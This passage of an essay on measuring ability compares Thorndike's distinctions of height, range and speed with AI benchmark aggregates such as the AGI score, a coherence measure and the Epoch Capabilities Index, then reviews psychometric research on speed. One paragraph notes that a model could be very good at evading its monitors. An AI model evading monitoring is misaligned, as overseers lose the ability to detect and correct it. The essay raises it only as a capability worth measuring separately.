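| P | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| R, in the time allowed | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| R, with twice the time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

If reaching a level means succeeding at half of its tasks, P's height is level 2, and Q and R reach at least level 4. If the standard were 60 percent, P's and R's heights would not change, but Q would not reach even level 1. At level 1, P and R have twice Q's range. R is the slowest and takes twice as long to finish.

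The score shows none of this, and even the full list of answers can mislead. R gets the same 20 tasks right as P in the time allowed, so a tester who marks unfinished tasks as wrong cannot tell R from P. If the tester shuffles the tasks, R finishes 20 from across the test, about five at each level, and looks like Q instead.

### How the mix of tasks reverses a ranking

The tester now changes how many tasks come from each level but keeps the total at 40. With 16, 12, 8 and 4 tasks at levels 1 to 4, P solves 28 tasks (16 + 12), or 70 percent, and Q solves 20 (8 + 6 + 4 + 2), or 50 percent. With 4, 8, 12 and 16 tasks, P solves 12 (4 + 8), or 30 percent, and Q again solves 20 (2 + 4 + 6 + 8), or 50 percent. P leads Q by 20 percentage points on the first version and trails by 20 on the second, although neither's ability has changed.

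The total score is an average of the success rates at the four levels, and each level counts in proportion to its number of tasks:

score = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃ + n₄s₄) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)

Here n₁ is the number of tasks at level 1 and s₁ is the share of them that the person solves, and likewise for the other levels. Q solves half of the tasks at every level, so Q's score is one half whatever the mix of tasks. P solves every task at the two easier levels and none at the two harder ones, so P's score is the proportion of easy tasks in the test. P scores higher than Q whenever more than half of the tasks are easy. For the same reason, the area of Thorndike's test-taker depended on how many tasks each level contained.

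R scores 50 percent on both versions if every task takes R the same amount of time. If harder tasks take longer, R finishes fewer than 20 on the second version, and R's score falls for a different reason from those that affect P's and Q's scores. Doubling the time limit on the original version, which has ten tasks at each level, would raise R's score to 100 percent. P and Q would stay at 50 percent, assuming they had already done all the tasks they could.

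### Thorndike's verdict on group tests

P's total rises and falls with the number of tasks per level, while P's height stays at level 2. This illustrates Thorndike and colleagues' conclusion that a group examination such as the Army Alpha does not strictly measure height, range or area. A time limit makes the score even harder to interpret, because a low total may then come from someone like R.

Thorndike and colleagues compared such an examination with five or six of their own forty-task bundles combined. Unlike the bundles, the examination has unequal numbers of tasks at its levels, and nobody has measured the distances between the levels. A tester who uses the bundles can report a person's height and their range at each level, as well as a total score.

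Thorndike and colleagues found that time limits mattered less in practice than the theory suggests. When Army psychologists gave the same examinations with normal time and with double time, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.967. J. R. Clark compared schoolchildren's scores on three standard tests with separate measures of the height and speed of their ability. After correction for measurement error, the scores correlated on average at 0.70 with height and 0.54 with speed. Thorndike and colleagues estimated that the correlation with speed would be only 0.28 among children with the same height of ability, though they had to guess one of the figures in that calculation.

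A correlation of 0.967 means that a longer time limit hardly changes the ranking of a large group, but it can still change the results of particular people. Thorndike and colleagues mention cautious workers who run out of time before reaching hard tasks they could have done, and others who spend a long time on tasks they end up failing. If R is one candidate in a hundred, the correlation stays high even though R's score is half what it should be.

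### Plain averages of AI benchmarks

Someone who averages an AI system's results can count every question equally or every benchmark equally, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose an easy benchmark has 1,000 questions and a hard one has 100. System X solves 95 percent of the easy questions and 10 percent of the hard ones, while System Y solves 80 percent and 40 percent.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
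| Every question counts equally | 87% | 76% |
| Every benchmark counts equally | 52.5% | 60% |

X wins the first comparison because easy questions make up ten elevenths of the total, and Y wins the second because the hard benchmark now has half the weight. A plain average measures how much was solved on one particular mix of tasks, which is useful to someone whose work has the same mix. It doesn't show the level at which the successes stop, or how fast the work was done. If the tester counts unfinished tasks as failures, speed does affect the average, but by an unknown amount, as it does for R.

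### The ten-part AGI score

Some aggregate scores have explicit weights. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It divides cognition into ten areas, following a leading theory of human abilities, and gives each area ten points out of a hundred.

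| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten simple abilities, such as reading a passage quickly, reacting to a signal, and moving a mouse pointer, are worth one speed point each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned three of these points, for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Speed also affects points outside these ten. Six of the points for retrieving memories are for fluency, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as the speed and ease of producing ideas, and one of the points for vision is for scanning a complex picture quickly and accurately.

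Because the total includes speed, a system can make up for a lack of ability by being fast. Full marks for speed would have raised GPT-5's total from 57 to 64 without it learning anything new, and some of those points could come from faster chips. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights treat two very different failures as equivalent. A system with 90 percent for speed and zero for storing memories gets nine points for the two, the same as one with 90 percent for knowledge and zero for speed. Reynolds thinks the first system lacks something essential to intelligence because it cannot retain anything new.

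The AGI score reflects variety, the number of different kinds of ability a system has, and Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the areas equally to give breadth priority. The score does not show height above the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a later system that could prove new theorems would get the same ten. The score also does not show range at any one level, because each area mixes easy and harder tasks. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic and calculus are worth two points each.

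Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90 percent overall but has a form of amnesia because it cannot store memories. They recommend publishing the ten separate results along with the total.

### Averages that penalise gaps

An ordinary average lets a strength in one area cancel a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages that allow less and less of this:

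M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The scores in the n areas are s₁ to sₙ, and p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores multiplied together. When p is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Two scores of 50 give 50 by all three methods. Scores of 90 and 10 also have an ordinary average of 50, but their geometric mean is 30 and their harmonic mean is 18.

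Fourati computes M for values of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average of the results as a single measure of coherence.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58 rather than 57, which doesn't affect the argument. GPT-5's coherence is low mainly because it scores zero for storing memories. To show how much a single gap matters, Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30 percent for storing memories and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would rise only from 58 to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

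A jump that large is a reason to doubt the 16 percent. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16 percent corresponds to replacing zero with 0.0001 percent. Using 1 percent instead would give a geometric mean of 39 percent, yet a short memory test couldn't distinguish an ability of 1 percent from one of 0.0001 percent. When a system scores zero on an ability, its coherence measure therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

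The method also assumes that the areas are equally difficult. If someone treats the four difficulty levels of the 40-task test as four areas, P's results have an ordinary average of 50 and a geometric mean of zero, while Q's have an average and a geometric mean of 50. By this measure Q is far more coherent than P. By Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure, P has the highest possible generality, because P solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. Every test-taker fails once tasks get hard enough, and that isn't a gap in the same sense as having no memory.

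Fourati's second application has this problem. It combines 17 benchmarks of very different difficulty, including the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, so a low result may mean a missing ability or just a hard benchmark. Fourati supports coherence as the better summary by noting that GPT-5's 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were 10 and 18 percent for two versions of the model. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a set of puzzles depends on how hard the puzzles are.

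The coherence measure reflects how balanced the scores are across areas, which the ordinary average does not, but it doesn't show which area is weak. Like the AGI score, it does not measure height above the human standard, and it includes speed as one of the ten areas. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the ordinary average as well.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

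The research group Epoch AI publishes an aggregate that measures something closer to height. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare AI models that had never taken the same tests. Their formula applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The left side is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ (sigma) is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model scores 50 percent.

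Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an alpha of 5. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4o will score σ(−1.15), or 24 percent, and GPT-5 will score σ(3.25), or 96 percent.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can work despite the missing scores because models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together.

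The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets the published scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 and places everything else relative to them. Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the statistical model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, reports that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

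We can treat the four levels of the 40-task test as benchmarks with difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an alpha of 1. The formula uses the percentage solved at each level, so adding more easy tasks no longer helps P. But it still gives P and Q the same capability, 2.5, and predicts that both will solve 82, 62, 38 and 18 percent of the tasks at the four levels. Neither does, because P's success drops suddenly and Q's does not drop. A single capability number cannot represent this difference.

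Changing the number of benchmarks can also bring back the reversal. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. P and Q were tied before, but if the tester splits level 4 into two benchmarks and keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed, the same answers lower P's capability to 2.4 and raise Q's to 3.1.

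Capability on this scale estimates height, averaged over many subjects, so the index does not show range, including gaps in particular subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as the formula predicts for a model with 160 overall.

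The formula does not include speed or price, but they can still affect the result because benchmark scores depend on how much computation the tester allows. A slow system that runs out of its allowance looks less capable, just as R does.

### Scores without natural units

Height, unlike range and speed, has no natural unit. Combining the three into one score also requires deciding how much of one counts as much as a given amount of another, and the tasks don't determine that. The AGI score gives one point for reading quickly and one for planning, but no measurement shows that the two should count equally.

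Even a score for height alone depends on a choice of scale. On a benchmark with an alpha of 1, a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73 percent when its capability is one unit higher, and 88 percent when it is two units higher. The second rise is smaller in percentage points, but both count as equal gains in capability under the formula because of the S-shaped curve chosen. Another curve that fitted the scores about as well could space the models differently while keeping them in the same order.

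Thorndike and colleagues saw the same difficulty in mental age, the unit of the Stanford-Binet test. A child who does as well as the typical eight-year-old has a mental age of eight. They called scores above a mental age of about 14 arbitrary. They added that a very small gain at the high ages may mean a very large increase in the number of tasks a person can do, while a large gain at the low ages may mean a small increase.

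Ho and colleagues admit it is unclear what a capability of 3 means. Epoch AI likewise calls an index value meaningless by itself, but says a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Claims about the pace of progress depend on that assumption. Suppose the best models in three successive years score 100, 110 and 130, so the yearly gain seems to double from 10 points to 20. If a different scale put the middle model at 115 and left the other two unchanged, the gain would be 15 points each year and progress would look steady.

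The measured size of a speed-up can depend heavily on the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in October of that year. The speed-up is more likely to be real because it appears on two scales built on different assumptions, but it is more than twice as large on one as on the other. Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time.

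### The case for one number

Despite these problems, a single number allows some comparisons that separate results do not. Most benchmarks can distinguish between models only within a narrow band of difficulty. Two early language models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and two recent ones might both get nearly everything right on an easy test. Neither benchmark can show how far the recent models are ahead of the early ones. An index that links many benchmarks can at least put all four models in order.

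Forecasts need a series of measurements on one scale. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out just afterwards.

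The line can also hide which company is making the progress. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread with later additions, points out that the index began rising faster in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. Someone who saw only the best score each month might conclude that the whole industry had sped up twice, when each company had sped up once.

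An index is also cheap to produce. Ho and colleagues combine benchmark results that Epoch AI had already run or collected, and the fit takes a few seconds. Timing professionals on long tasks, as METR does, costs far more. For some research, the choice of index hardly matters. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used its own capability index, then repeated one of its main estimates with Epoch AI's. The two indices correlated at 0.95, and the estimates were 2.27 and 2.34. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how far academic papers on AI lag behind the best models, repeated two of its tests with an index from Artificial Analysis on the 55 percent of papers for which that index was available, and the results pointed in the same direction.

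Rules about dangerous capabilities often need a measure with a threshold. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies signed commitments to take certain precautions if their models reach certain capabilities. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy argues that such plans rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to be accurate enough. The 40-task test shows one way they could fail. A rule that took effect at 60 percent would apply to P on the version with many easy tasks but not on the version with many hard ones.

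### A limit based on one scale

OpenAI and Anthropic debated such thresholds in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, right after its first stage of training. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of data from its own code, and that these losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

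Loss is convenient because it changes smoothly and, unlike a benchmark, doesn't run out of hard questions. But it is also an average, taken over all the text in the data, easy or hard. It doesn't show speed, and the same improvement could come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from much better ones in a few difficult places.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's losses and compared their trend with that of a capability index. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example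 from the exchange. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

The two scales can even rank models in opposite orders. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it predicted text better, but scored only 137 on the index. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher on the index. Companies could also respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

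Kaplan therefore uses a single capability scale to show what loss leaves out, but he does not propose that scale as the only limit. According to oaoage, he wants separate measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A model could have a modest overall index and still be very good at evading its monitors, and one combined number would not show that.

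### Publishing results task by task

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to stop relying on aggregate scores alone, to break performance down by the features of the tasks, and to publish the result for every test item. The ADeLe ratings of what each question demands are one later attempt to make such breakdowns possible. Ho and colleagues, whose index is among the most widely used aggregates, also call for item-level results. These would let them fit their formula to single questions and avoid the extra weight that a benchmark gets when it is split.

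A useful record of the 40-task test would have one row per task, giving the difficulty level, whether the answer was right, wrong or unfinished, and the time taken. The difficulty levels would distinguish P from Q, and the unfinished tasks would distinguish R from both. Repeated attempts would also make it possible to measure consistency. Readers could calculate a total from the rows using whatever weights suited their purpose, but they couldn't recover the rows from a total of 50 percent.

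There are practical objections to publishing item-level results. If a benchmark's questions become public, AI companies may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will mean less. The tester can avoid most of this by identifying each question only by a number and a difficulty level, though outsiders then cannot check whether a question is faulty. A file with thousands of rows is also no help to a minister or a customer, who will still ask for a summary. The stronger case for item-level results is that several people can summarise the same file in different ways and see whether their conclusions agree. This isn't yet possible for many AI benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, for example, worked from averages because the item-level results weren't available.

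## Whether the three go together in people

A score that mixed height, range and speed would do little harm if all three put people in the same order, so that those who could do harder tasks could also do more tasks and do them faster. In the 1920s, Thorndike and colleagues tested whether this was so, and found that height goes together very closely with range but much less closely with speed. Psychologists have argued about speed ever since.

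Most of the evidence consists of correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Suppose two abilities follow bell curves and correlate at 0.9. If you pick two people at random, the one who is better at the first ability is also better at the second 86 times in 100. With a correlation of 0.5, this happens two times in three, and with a correlation of 0, half the time. A negative correlation means that people with more of one ability tend to have less of the other.

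### Height and range

Thorndike and colleagues compared each person's height with the share of single tasks they got right at several levels of difficulty. The table gives the average correlation in five groups, before and after correcting for luck in the measurements.

| People in the group | Correlation as measured | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 237 | 0.875 | 1.06 |
| 189 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
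| 246 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 192 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 63 university students | 0.82 | 1.08 |

The corrected values average 1.03, although no real correlation can exceed 1.

The correction itself is reasonable. Anyone who takes two equivalent versions of a test gets slightly different scores, because of lucky guesses and careless slips. The correlation between the two versions is the test's reliability. Luck also weakens the correlation between two different measures, so the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a formula to estimate what perfect measures would show:

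corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In the group of 237, the reliability was about 0.76 for the share of tasks right and 0.90 for height. The corrected correlation is therefore 0.875 / √(0.76 × 0.90), or 1.06.

A result above 1 is a warning that something in the calculation is wrong. Chance differences between samples can push a value slightly above 1, and so can reliabilities that are too low. Thorndike and colleagues had to estimate some of their reliabilities by adding 0.03 to the correlation between neighbouring levels, a method they admitted was insecure.

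More seriously, both measures came from the same answers. The 63 students' heights came from their results on four bundles of forty tasks and a fifth, harder one. Their range was the share of tasks they got right in those same four bundles, so a lucky guess there raised both figures. Spearman's formula assumes that luck in one measure is unrelated to luck in the other.

Suppose, for example, that the true correlation is 0.9 and both measures have a reliability of 0.8. If luck affects each measure separately, the measured correlation is 0.72 and the formula gives 0.9. If half of the luck is common to both measures, the measured correlation is 0.82 and the formula gives 1.025. A true correlation of about 0.9 could therefore produce an average close to Thorndike's.

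Averaging also hides the fact that the corrected correlations peak at the middle levels. In the group of 246, the correlations at five levels, from easiest to hardest, were 0.76, 1.03, 1.20, 1.00 and 0.87. In another group of 162 people, they were 0.64 at the easiest of six levels, 1.20 at the fourth and 0.80 at the hardest. The peak is presumably in the middle because most people in the group reach their height near there. A person's height is the level where the share right falls to half, so range and height can hardly differ at that level. Further away, they can differ more. Thorndike and colleagues thought it perhaps unwise to average values that differed so regularly.

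Their general conclusion still looks sound for the kind of test they used, since even the uncorrected correlations average between 0.76 and 0.88. Real people mostly resemble P in the invented 40-task test, who succeeds less often as tasks get harder. Very few resemble Q, who solves half of the tasks at every level. The main exceptions were people who were much better or worse at arithmetic than at language. Thorndike and colleagues expected the correlation to be lower if picture puzzles and questions about music and art replaced the vocabulary and directions, but still high for any test of ideas and symbols.

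They also reported that height is closely related to area, the total number of tasks a person can do. This evidence is weaker, because they credited each person with all forty tasks at every level below the easiest one that person tried. Someone who got 37 tasks right in the easiest bundle and none in any harder one would have an area of 957 tasks, 920 of them from levels that nobody had tested. People who started with harder bundles received even more credit. Part of the link between height and area therefore comes from how they calculated area.

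### Height and speed

Thorndike and colleagues saw two practical reasons to find out how closely speed correlates with height. If the correlation were very strong, a tester could measure intellect by timing people on easy tasks, and if it were very weak, group tests ought to give less credit for speed.

Their main evidence came from Hunsicker, who tested 82 adults and 81 schoolchildren individually in 1925. She timed them on easy arithmetic problems and easy sentences with missing words, counting only work with almost no errors. She then gave them harder and harder tasks until they could no longer get half right. The table shows the correlations between speed and height, corrected for unreliability.

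| Group | Arithmetic | Sentence completion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 adults | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 54 adults | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 32 children | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 49 children | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

When height and speed correlate at 0.47, the person with the greater height in a pair is also the faster one only about 66 times in 100. A third of the people with above-average height would be slower than average.

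Thorndike and colleagues then timed the 63 university students on a mixture of easy tasks. Speed correlated at 0.40 with height, or 0.42 among students who made the same number of errors. The researchers didn't know how reliable their measure of speed was, but estimated its reliability at between 0.7 and 0.9. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation would be between 0.47 and 0.53, close to Hunsicker's average.

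The gap between 0.47 and the 1.03 for height and range is partly due to method. Hunsicker measured speed on easy tasks and height on hard ones, so a lucky guess couldn't raise both. If Thorndike and colleagues had measured range and height on separate tasks, their correlation would probably have been lower, though it would have had to fall by more than half to reach 0.47.

Among the schoolchildren Clark studied, height and speed correlated at 0.76 in arithmetic and 0.40 in sentence completion, after correction. Thorndike and colleagues suspected that Clark's measures of speed contained large errors and perhaps partly reflected height. They estimated that height would correlate at 0.58 with intelligence scores among children of equal speed, about twice their estimate for speed among children of equal height.

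They concluded that speed at easy tasks was a poor substitute for height, except perhaps when very little testing time was available. For a half-hour test, they recommended five levels of increasing difficulty, each with ten vocabulary words and five arithmetic problems, over a speed test.

### Spearman's case for a single factor

Spearman (1927) disagreed that speed and level were different abilities. In *The Abilities of Man*, he argued that every mental test depends on one general factor, which he called *g*, and on something specific to that test. He wrote of the "goodness" of a response rather than its height, meaning roughly how clearly and correctly a person thinks. He thought *g* governs both goodness and speed. If everyone has ample time, differences in *g* appear as differences in goodness, and if everyone can do the task, they appear as differences in speed.

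A moderate correlation between height and speed is compatible with Spearman's theory. If a test of height and a test of speed each correlated at 0.7 with *g* and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, almost exactly what Hunsicker found. Evidence against the theory would have to show that speed tests correlate with one another more strongly than *g* can explain.

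Spearman and his colleague Hart had looked for a separate ability for speed. On average, the goodness of one performance correlated at 0.21 with the goodness of another and at 0.23 with the other's speed, while the speeds of two performances correlated at 0.28. Spearman judged these differences too small to indicate such an ability.

Bernstein's 1924 experiment gave him stronger support. Bernstein gave boys several kinds of test, including analogies and sentence completion, and varied the length of each so that the boys had to work at four different paces. Their scores on hurried tests agreed no better with one another than with their scores on leisurely tests, although they should have agreed better if some boys had a special gift for speed. Two hurried tests correlated at 0.840, two leisurely ones at 0.854, and a hurried test with a leisurely one at 0.856.

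Teachers had also judged how slow each boy was, while trying to ignore his intelligence. Their judgments correlated at only 0.075 with how the boys' scores differed between hurried and leisurely tests. The boys they considered quick tended to do well on both, so the teachers had mostly been judging intelligence. Some boys seemed slow for other reasons. One had a bad stammer and had given up speaking in class, and others refused to answer until they were sure.

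Bernstein's results are good evidence about tests in which people reason under moderate time pressure, such as the army's. They are weaker evidence about speed in simple work, because a hurried analogies test still mostly measures skill at analogies. Spearman gives an example, from Carothers, in which speed at a cancellation task and speed at naming words were correlated more than *g* could explain. He attributed this to some people trying to be fast on both, and called the influence "adventitious". Anyone interpreting a timed score would still want to know about it.

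Spearman found the argument from the speed-accuracy trade-off most convincing. He reasoned that because people can gain accuracy by slowing down and speed by being careless, both must depend on the same factor. This doesn't follow, because the trade-off exists only within one person, as van der Linden (2009) stresses. Every runner can go farther at a slower pace, but we can't infer from this that the best sprinters are also the best marathon runners.

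Spearman also cited the army's double-time trial as evidence that intelligence tests measure more than speed. The men's average score had risen by about 30 percent, but their ranking had barely changed. At the University of Iowa, students complained that Thorndike's intelligence test had been too short for them to do themselves justice. Ruch and Koerth then gave the Army Alpha to the 72 lowest and 52 highest scorers. The students worked for the normal time, then for the same time again, and then for as long as they liked. The slowest took four and a half times the normal limit. Scores rose by 17 percent with the first extension and by another 4 percent with the second. The correlation between normal-time and double-time scores was 0.966, and between double-time and unlimited-time scores 0.945.

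These figures are weak evidence on whether speed and height are the same ability. Each later score in Iowa included all the points from the earlier one, so the two were bound to correlate. A correlation of 0.966 could arise even if the extra points were unrelated to the original score, provided they varied only about a quarter as much from person to person. Ruch and Koerth also left out everyone in the middle, which makes a correlation look stronger.

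### Jensen's case for mental speed

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen gave speed a more basic role, proposing that the speed of elementary mental processes contributes to *g* (described in Schmitz and Wilhelm, 2019, *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*). People differ in how fast they take in information and retrieve it from short-term and long-term memory, and these differences affect how well they do on more demanding tasks. According to *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Jensen speculated that the differences have a neurological origin.

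One possible link is working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment. Someone who works through a problem quickly may finish before forgetting the early steps. Speed would then be a cause of height, because a slow thinker would be unable to solve some hard problems even with unlimited time.

To test the idea, researchers use tasks so simple that nearly everyone gets them right. In the Hick task, people watch one or more squares on a screen and press the matching key when a sign appears in one of them. Schmitz and Wilhelm cite a review of many studies in which correlations between intelligence and reaction times on simple tasks ranged from −0.22 to −0.45. The correlations are negative because more intelligent people tended to have shorter reaction times. Another review found correlations of −0.18 for the Hick task with one square and −0.28 with four. At −0.28, the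 quicker of two people is also the more intelligent about 59 times in 100.

Correlations of this size show that speed and intelligence have something in common, but they are too weak for basic speed to be the main source of *g*. Schmitz and Wilhelm also point out that the link gets stronger as the task gets more complex. If basic speed alone were responsible, the link should be strongest for the simplest task.

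Their own results support Jensen more. They gave 125 people, mostly university students, nine speed tasks on paper and the same nine on a computer. People had to find a target among other symbols, compare strings of characters, or replace symbols according to a key. A general measure of speed on the computer correlated at 0.66 with working memory capacity, far more than a single reaction-time task usually does with intelligence. The paper measure correlated at only 0.46. The two measures correlated with each other at 0.64, although the tasks were as similar as possible. Even for the simplest tasks, how fast people appear to be therefore depends a good deal on how the tester measures it.

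None of these correlations can show that speed is the cause. People may do well on both kinds of test because they are good at controlling their attention. Mashburn and colleagues (2023) reviewed the history of both explanations and concluded that attention is more fundamental. Tsukahara and colleagues (2025) studied a standard measure in this research called inspection time, the shortest time a person can see a figure and still judge it correctly. They found that it depends on the ability to control attention, especially to sustain it over time, so a poor score on such a test may mean that the person's mind wandered.

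### Separate factors for speed and level

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain a table of correlations. In 1945, Davidson and Carroll applied it to the scores of the students who had switched coloured pencils partway through their tests. They found one set of factors for level and another for speed. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* reports that the ordinary time-limit scores correlated with both.

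Nummenmaa (1960) explains in *Factors of Level and Speed of Intelligence* that if speed and level are separate, a time-limit score is a weighted mix of the two, and the length of the limit determines the weights. A tester who wants to predict, say, success at work could then do at least as well by measuring the two separately and choosing the best weights.

Nummenmaa complained that opinions about speed rested more on assumption than on research. He quotes one author who said that popular opinion was nearly unanimous in treating speed as a separate ability, and another who thought people ordinarily assume that those who can solve hard problems also work faster. He also explained why factor studies might miss speed. Researchers who give dozens of tests to the same people must keep each one short, and a short test needs many easy questions to be reliable, so speed matters on most of them. The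 researchers then name the factors after the tests' content. The "number" factor, for instance, usually comes from easy sums under a tight time limit, so it could equally be called speed at arithmetic.

Carroll returned to the question in 1993 by reanalyzing 461 data sets collected between 1925 and 1987. He arranged abilities in three layers, with one general ability at the top, eight broad ones below it, and about 66 narrow ones at the bottom. Three of the broad abilities are kinds of speed: speed of reaction and decision, speed at simple clerical work, and fluency in retrieving words and ideas from memory. He also separated speed from level within reasoning, acquired knowledge and visual perception. For example, matching two simple shapes quickly is a different ability from working out where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet of paper.

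In Carroll's scheme, as in Spearman's view, a general ability affects both speed and level. But the scheme contradicts Spearman's claim that the two are interchangeable and that speed has no factor of its own. Carroll concluded that general ability is mainly a matter of level, despite the research on reaction times. He also acknowledged that most of the studies had not adequately accounted for guessing, motivation and unfinished questions.

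Experiments with single tasks have found an even sharper separation. Lohman had people mentally rotate and combine shapes, and found no correlation between how fast they solved simple items and how likely they were to solve complex ones of the same kind. In another experiment, people memorised ten pairs of common words. Their vocabulary size strongly predicted how many pairs they remembered. Their speed at classifying words mattered only when they had half a second to study each pair.

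It is less clear whether speed is one ability or several. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* notes that some researchers found a general speed factor across many tests, but it is uncertain whether speed with words is the same ability as speed with shapes or numbers. How fast someone does easy sums may therefore be a poor predictor of how fast they read.

### What a time limit adds

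When a reasoning test has a time limit, fast people can gain points just by finishing. The score may then correlate with mental speed even if reasoning ability doesn't. Wilhelm and Schulze examined this in 2002 by giving 367 people reasoning tests with strict and generous limits.

Reasoning scores under the strict and generous time limits correlated at 0.64, or 0.93 after correction for unreliability, so both measured largely the same thing. After the same correction, speed at simple paper-and-pencil tasks correlated at 0.65 with reasoning under the strict limit and at 0.45 with reasoning under the generous one. Squaring these correlations shows that speed and reasoning shared 42 percent of their variation under the strict limit and 20 percent under the generous one, so the strict limit accounted for only part of the link.

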